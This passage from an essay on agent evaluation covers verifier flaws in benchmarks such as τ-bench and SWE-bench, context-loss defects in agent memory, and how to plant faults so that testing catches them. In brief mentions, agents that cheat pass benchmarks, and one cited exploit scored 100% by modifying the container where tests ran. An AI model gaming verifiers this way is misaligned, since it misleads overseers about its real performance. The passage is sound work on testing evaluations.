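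A do-nothing agent would have caught only part of the WebArena problem. Finding the SWE-Lancer fault requires an agent that tries to cheat, and finding the KernelBench fault requires code that is wrong only for unusual inputs. The OSWorld tasks broke after release, so testers need to rerun correct solutions periodically.

At least eight of the ten benchmarks had published no result for a trivial agent. Filling in a checklist doesn't replace running such an agent. τ-bench gets full credit in the assessment table for having no implementation vulnerabilities, even though a do-nothing agent passes 38% of its airline tasks. It also gets credit for having reference solutions, but these could all pass without revealing the problem, because the verifier's main fault is accepting runs that should fail.

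### What later versions corrected

According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, τ³-bench introduced corrected tasks in March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original version as outdated. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Every fix for an ambiguous company rule changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions and left the rule unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now require opposite answers about whether a workaround is allowed.

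These changes don't show whether a do-nothing agent still passes the tasks that call for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues include a run by a do-nothing agent among their test cases for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and discard any wrong solution that the official verifier accepts. This protects their own results, but anyone who relies on the official score still has to run the do-nothing agent.

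Leaderboards also need checking. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one scaffold's results because its built-in examples included tasks from the test. Zhang and colleagues also cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. These benchmarks' verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, much as in SWE-Lancer.

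### A broken memory that still produced rewards

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental memory defect. The team was training a model to work in a Linux terminal on tasks that could take more than 300 turns. In one training campaign, the requested length of the summaries did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs reached their time limits. The system still produced runs and rewards as usual.

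The failure rate of the summaries is the most direct evidence of the memory fault, because it measures the memory mechanism itself. The repeated work shows how the fault affected the agents. The steady supply of runs and rewards did not help to find it. The longer runs and time-outs are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent may take more turns because it is doing useful extra work, because the reward encourages repetition, or because it has lost its context. They warn that a penalty for long runs would have left the memory fault in place.

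The fault was an accident rather than part of a controlled comparison, so some of the eight extra turns could have come from other changes during training. Yang and colleagues don't compare rewards before and after the fault, so it is unclear how much the agents' scores suffered.

An evaluation can collect the same evidence with little extra work by logging how many summaries each run attempted, how many succeeded, how long they were, and which commands the agent repeated. A tester could also break the summaries on purpose in the same way. If an agent scores as well when 98% of its summaries fail as when none do, the test hardly depends on them.

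T1's training also shows how long runs can go missing without changing the run count. To save time, the scheduler started more runs than it needed, kept the first ones to finish and cancelled the rest. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561 runs, but the counter still showed a full batch. Slow runs are more likely to be long or difficult, so an evaluation that drops unfinished runs may lose the ones most likely to contain a late failure.

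### How verifier errors shrink a difference

Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*. The verifier wrongly fails a share *a* of correct runs and wrongly passes a share *b* of incorrect ones. The observed success rate is then

*P* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

If both error rates are the same for two agents, the difference between their scores shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*.

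Peng and colleagues cite an audit of graded runs from the 2026 benchmark DeepSWE (not the DeepSWE-preview agent discussed earlier). A judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written verifiers and 32.4% of those from tests inherited from the original code changes. One likely reason is that developers write such tests for their own solution, which may not be the only valid one.

The table shows what these rates would mean for two agents with true success rates of 60% and 50%, if every disagreement were a verifier error and *a* and *b* were equal. The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power.

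| Verifier errors | Observed scores | Difference | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% and 50.0% | 10.0 points | 385 |
| 1.4% | 59.7% and 50.0% | 9.7 points | 408 |
| 32.4% | 53.5% and 50.0% | 3.5 points | 3,160 |

With the inherited tests, the comparison needs about eight times as many runs. This estimate is probably pessimistic, because the judge can be wrong too. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judge checked 207 cases on which the human annotators had agreed and flagged rule violations in 159 of them. Its agreement with the humans was close to chance. *VeriCUA* (2026) treats disagreement more cautiously. Its verifier contradicted the official label in 81 of 814 runs, and a different model reviewed each of those cases without seeing either verdict.

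Rejecting valid solutions and accepting wrong ones have different effects, and the mix of these errors varies between benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions in 14.0% of the failures it audited. Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often than they rejected valid ones.

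A single overall error rate is therefore not enough to correct a score. For BIRD, a test of writing database queries, Zhu and colleagues use an estimate that 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. They lower the best system's score from 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%, assuming that a pass and a failure are equally likely to be wrong. If correct and incorrect answers are instead equally likely to be misjudged, the formula above gives a true rate of about 82%, which is higher than the original score.

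Known cases let the tester estimate the two rates separately. The share of correct solutions that fail the test is an estimate of *a*, and the share of incorrect solutions that pass is an estimate of *b*. Zhang and colleagues caution that real attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones, so these estimates may be too optimistic.

Verifier errors can create a horizon residual. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails 5% of correct results. In the four-repair example, the prediction multiplies four measured success rates, so it includes this error four times, while the full run is checked only at the end and includes it once. This makes the residual 0.15 too low, about the size of the whole effect estimated from ChainSWE.

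### Planting a memory defect

Salle and colleagues deliberately degraded an agent's memory by removing its earlier reasoning from the history before a model summarised it. On PaperBench, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not drop noticeably. On ProgramBench, no model's score changed significantly. The same defect can therefore be visible with one model and test but not with another, though the PaperBench results are only suggestive because there were so few runs.

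This kind of removal affects many facts at once, so removing a single fact gives a clearer check. *Slipstream* (2026) shows how a single fact can be lost by accident. An agent was choosing between three people, its summary dropped the right one, and the agent never recovered.

*KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can produce the same summary, so the agent can't tell from the summary which history was real. A tester can use this to calculate the score a defective agent should get.

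The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent moves a company's client files to new servers. Early in the run, a message says that one client's files must stay in Dublin. A second version of the task is identical except that the message says Lisbon. The agent can read the message only once and has to store the files much later.

1. At the first compaction after the message, the scaffold deletes the city from the summary and from any notes. The intact agent keeps it.
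2. In a comparison run, the scaffold deletes an unrelated sentence of similar length, to check whether editing the summary does harm in itself.
3. In another run, the scaffold deletes the city but puts it back just before the agent stores the files.
4. The tester moves the storage step so that one, five or ten compactions come before it, without changing the total amount of work.

Without the city, the agent sees the same text in both versions. If it chooses Dublin with probability *g*, it is right with probability *g* in one version and 1 − *g* in the other, so its average accuracy is 50% whatever the value of *g*. Other mistakes can lower its score, but a rate clearly above 50% means the city has leaked.

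| Compactions before the storage step | Intact agent | Unrelated sentence removed | City removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 91% | 48% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 47% |
| 10 | 60% | 61% | 46% |

The 44-point gap in the first row shows that the test can detect the loss of this fact, and 14 runs of each agent would be enough to find a gap that large. Finding no gap could have meant that the agent found the city elsewhere or that the verifier did not check where the files ended up.

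The other rows measure the intact agent's memory. The defective agent's score barely changes, so the rest of the task is about equally hard at every distance. If the intact agent either remembers the city or guesses, the share of runs in which it remembers is its score divided by the defective agent's score, minus one, which gives 92%, 72% and 30%. The decline therefore comes from context loss, not from ordinary compounding of errors.

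I would measure distance in compactions rather than tokens. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, history length was almost uncorrelated with success after compaction within each type of task. Whether a summary keeps the fact that a later step needs probably matters more.

The tester also has to make sure that the intact agent doesn't have the defect being tested. Salle and colleagues cite a study, mostly of open-weight models, in which user constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17% of compactions. If the first summary omits the city even though the tester didn't remove it, both agents have the same defect and the first row shows no gap. For that row, the tester should add the city to the intact agent's summary whenever it is missing.

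The runs with the restored city serve the same purpose as the reminders suggested for HORIZON's failures. They distinguish failures caused by the missing fact from failures with other causes Jarmak mentions, such as a tool timing out or the agent ignoring evidence it still has.

The planted fact must also carry enough weight in the score. If the location of these files is one of 20 equally weighted checks, the 44-point gap becomes 2.2 points in the total, which random variation could easily hide. The tester should report that check separately.

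Deleting a fact tests for context loss, but an agent can also act on a false record. After excluding the broken scenario, *Prune the Summary, Not the History* found that in 29 of the 35 remaining failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. To test for this error, the scaffold can replace "Dublin" with "Lisbon" in the summary. An agent that trusts the summary will then nearly always choose the wrong city, so its score should fall well below the 50% it could get by guessing.
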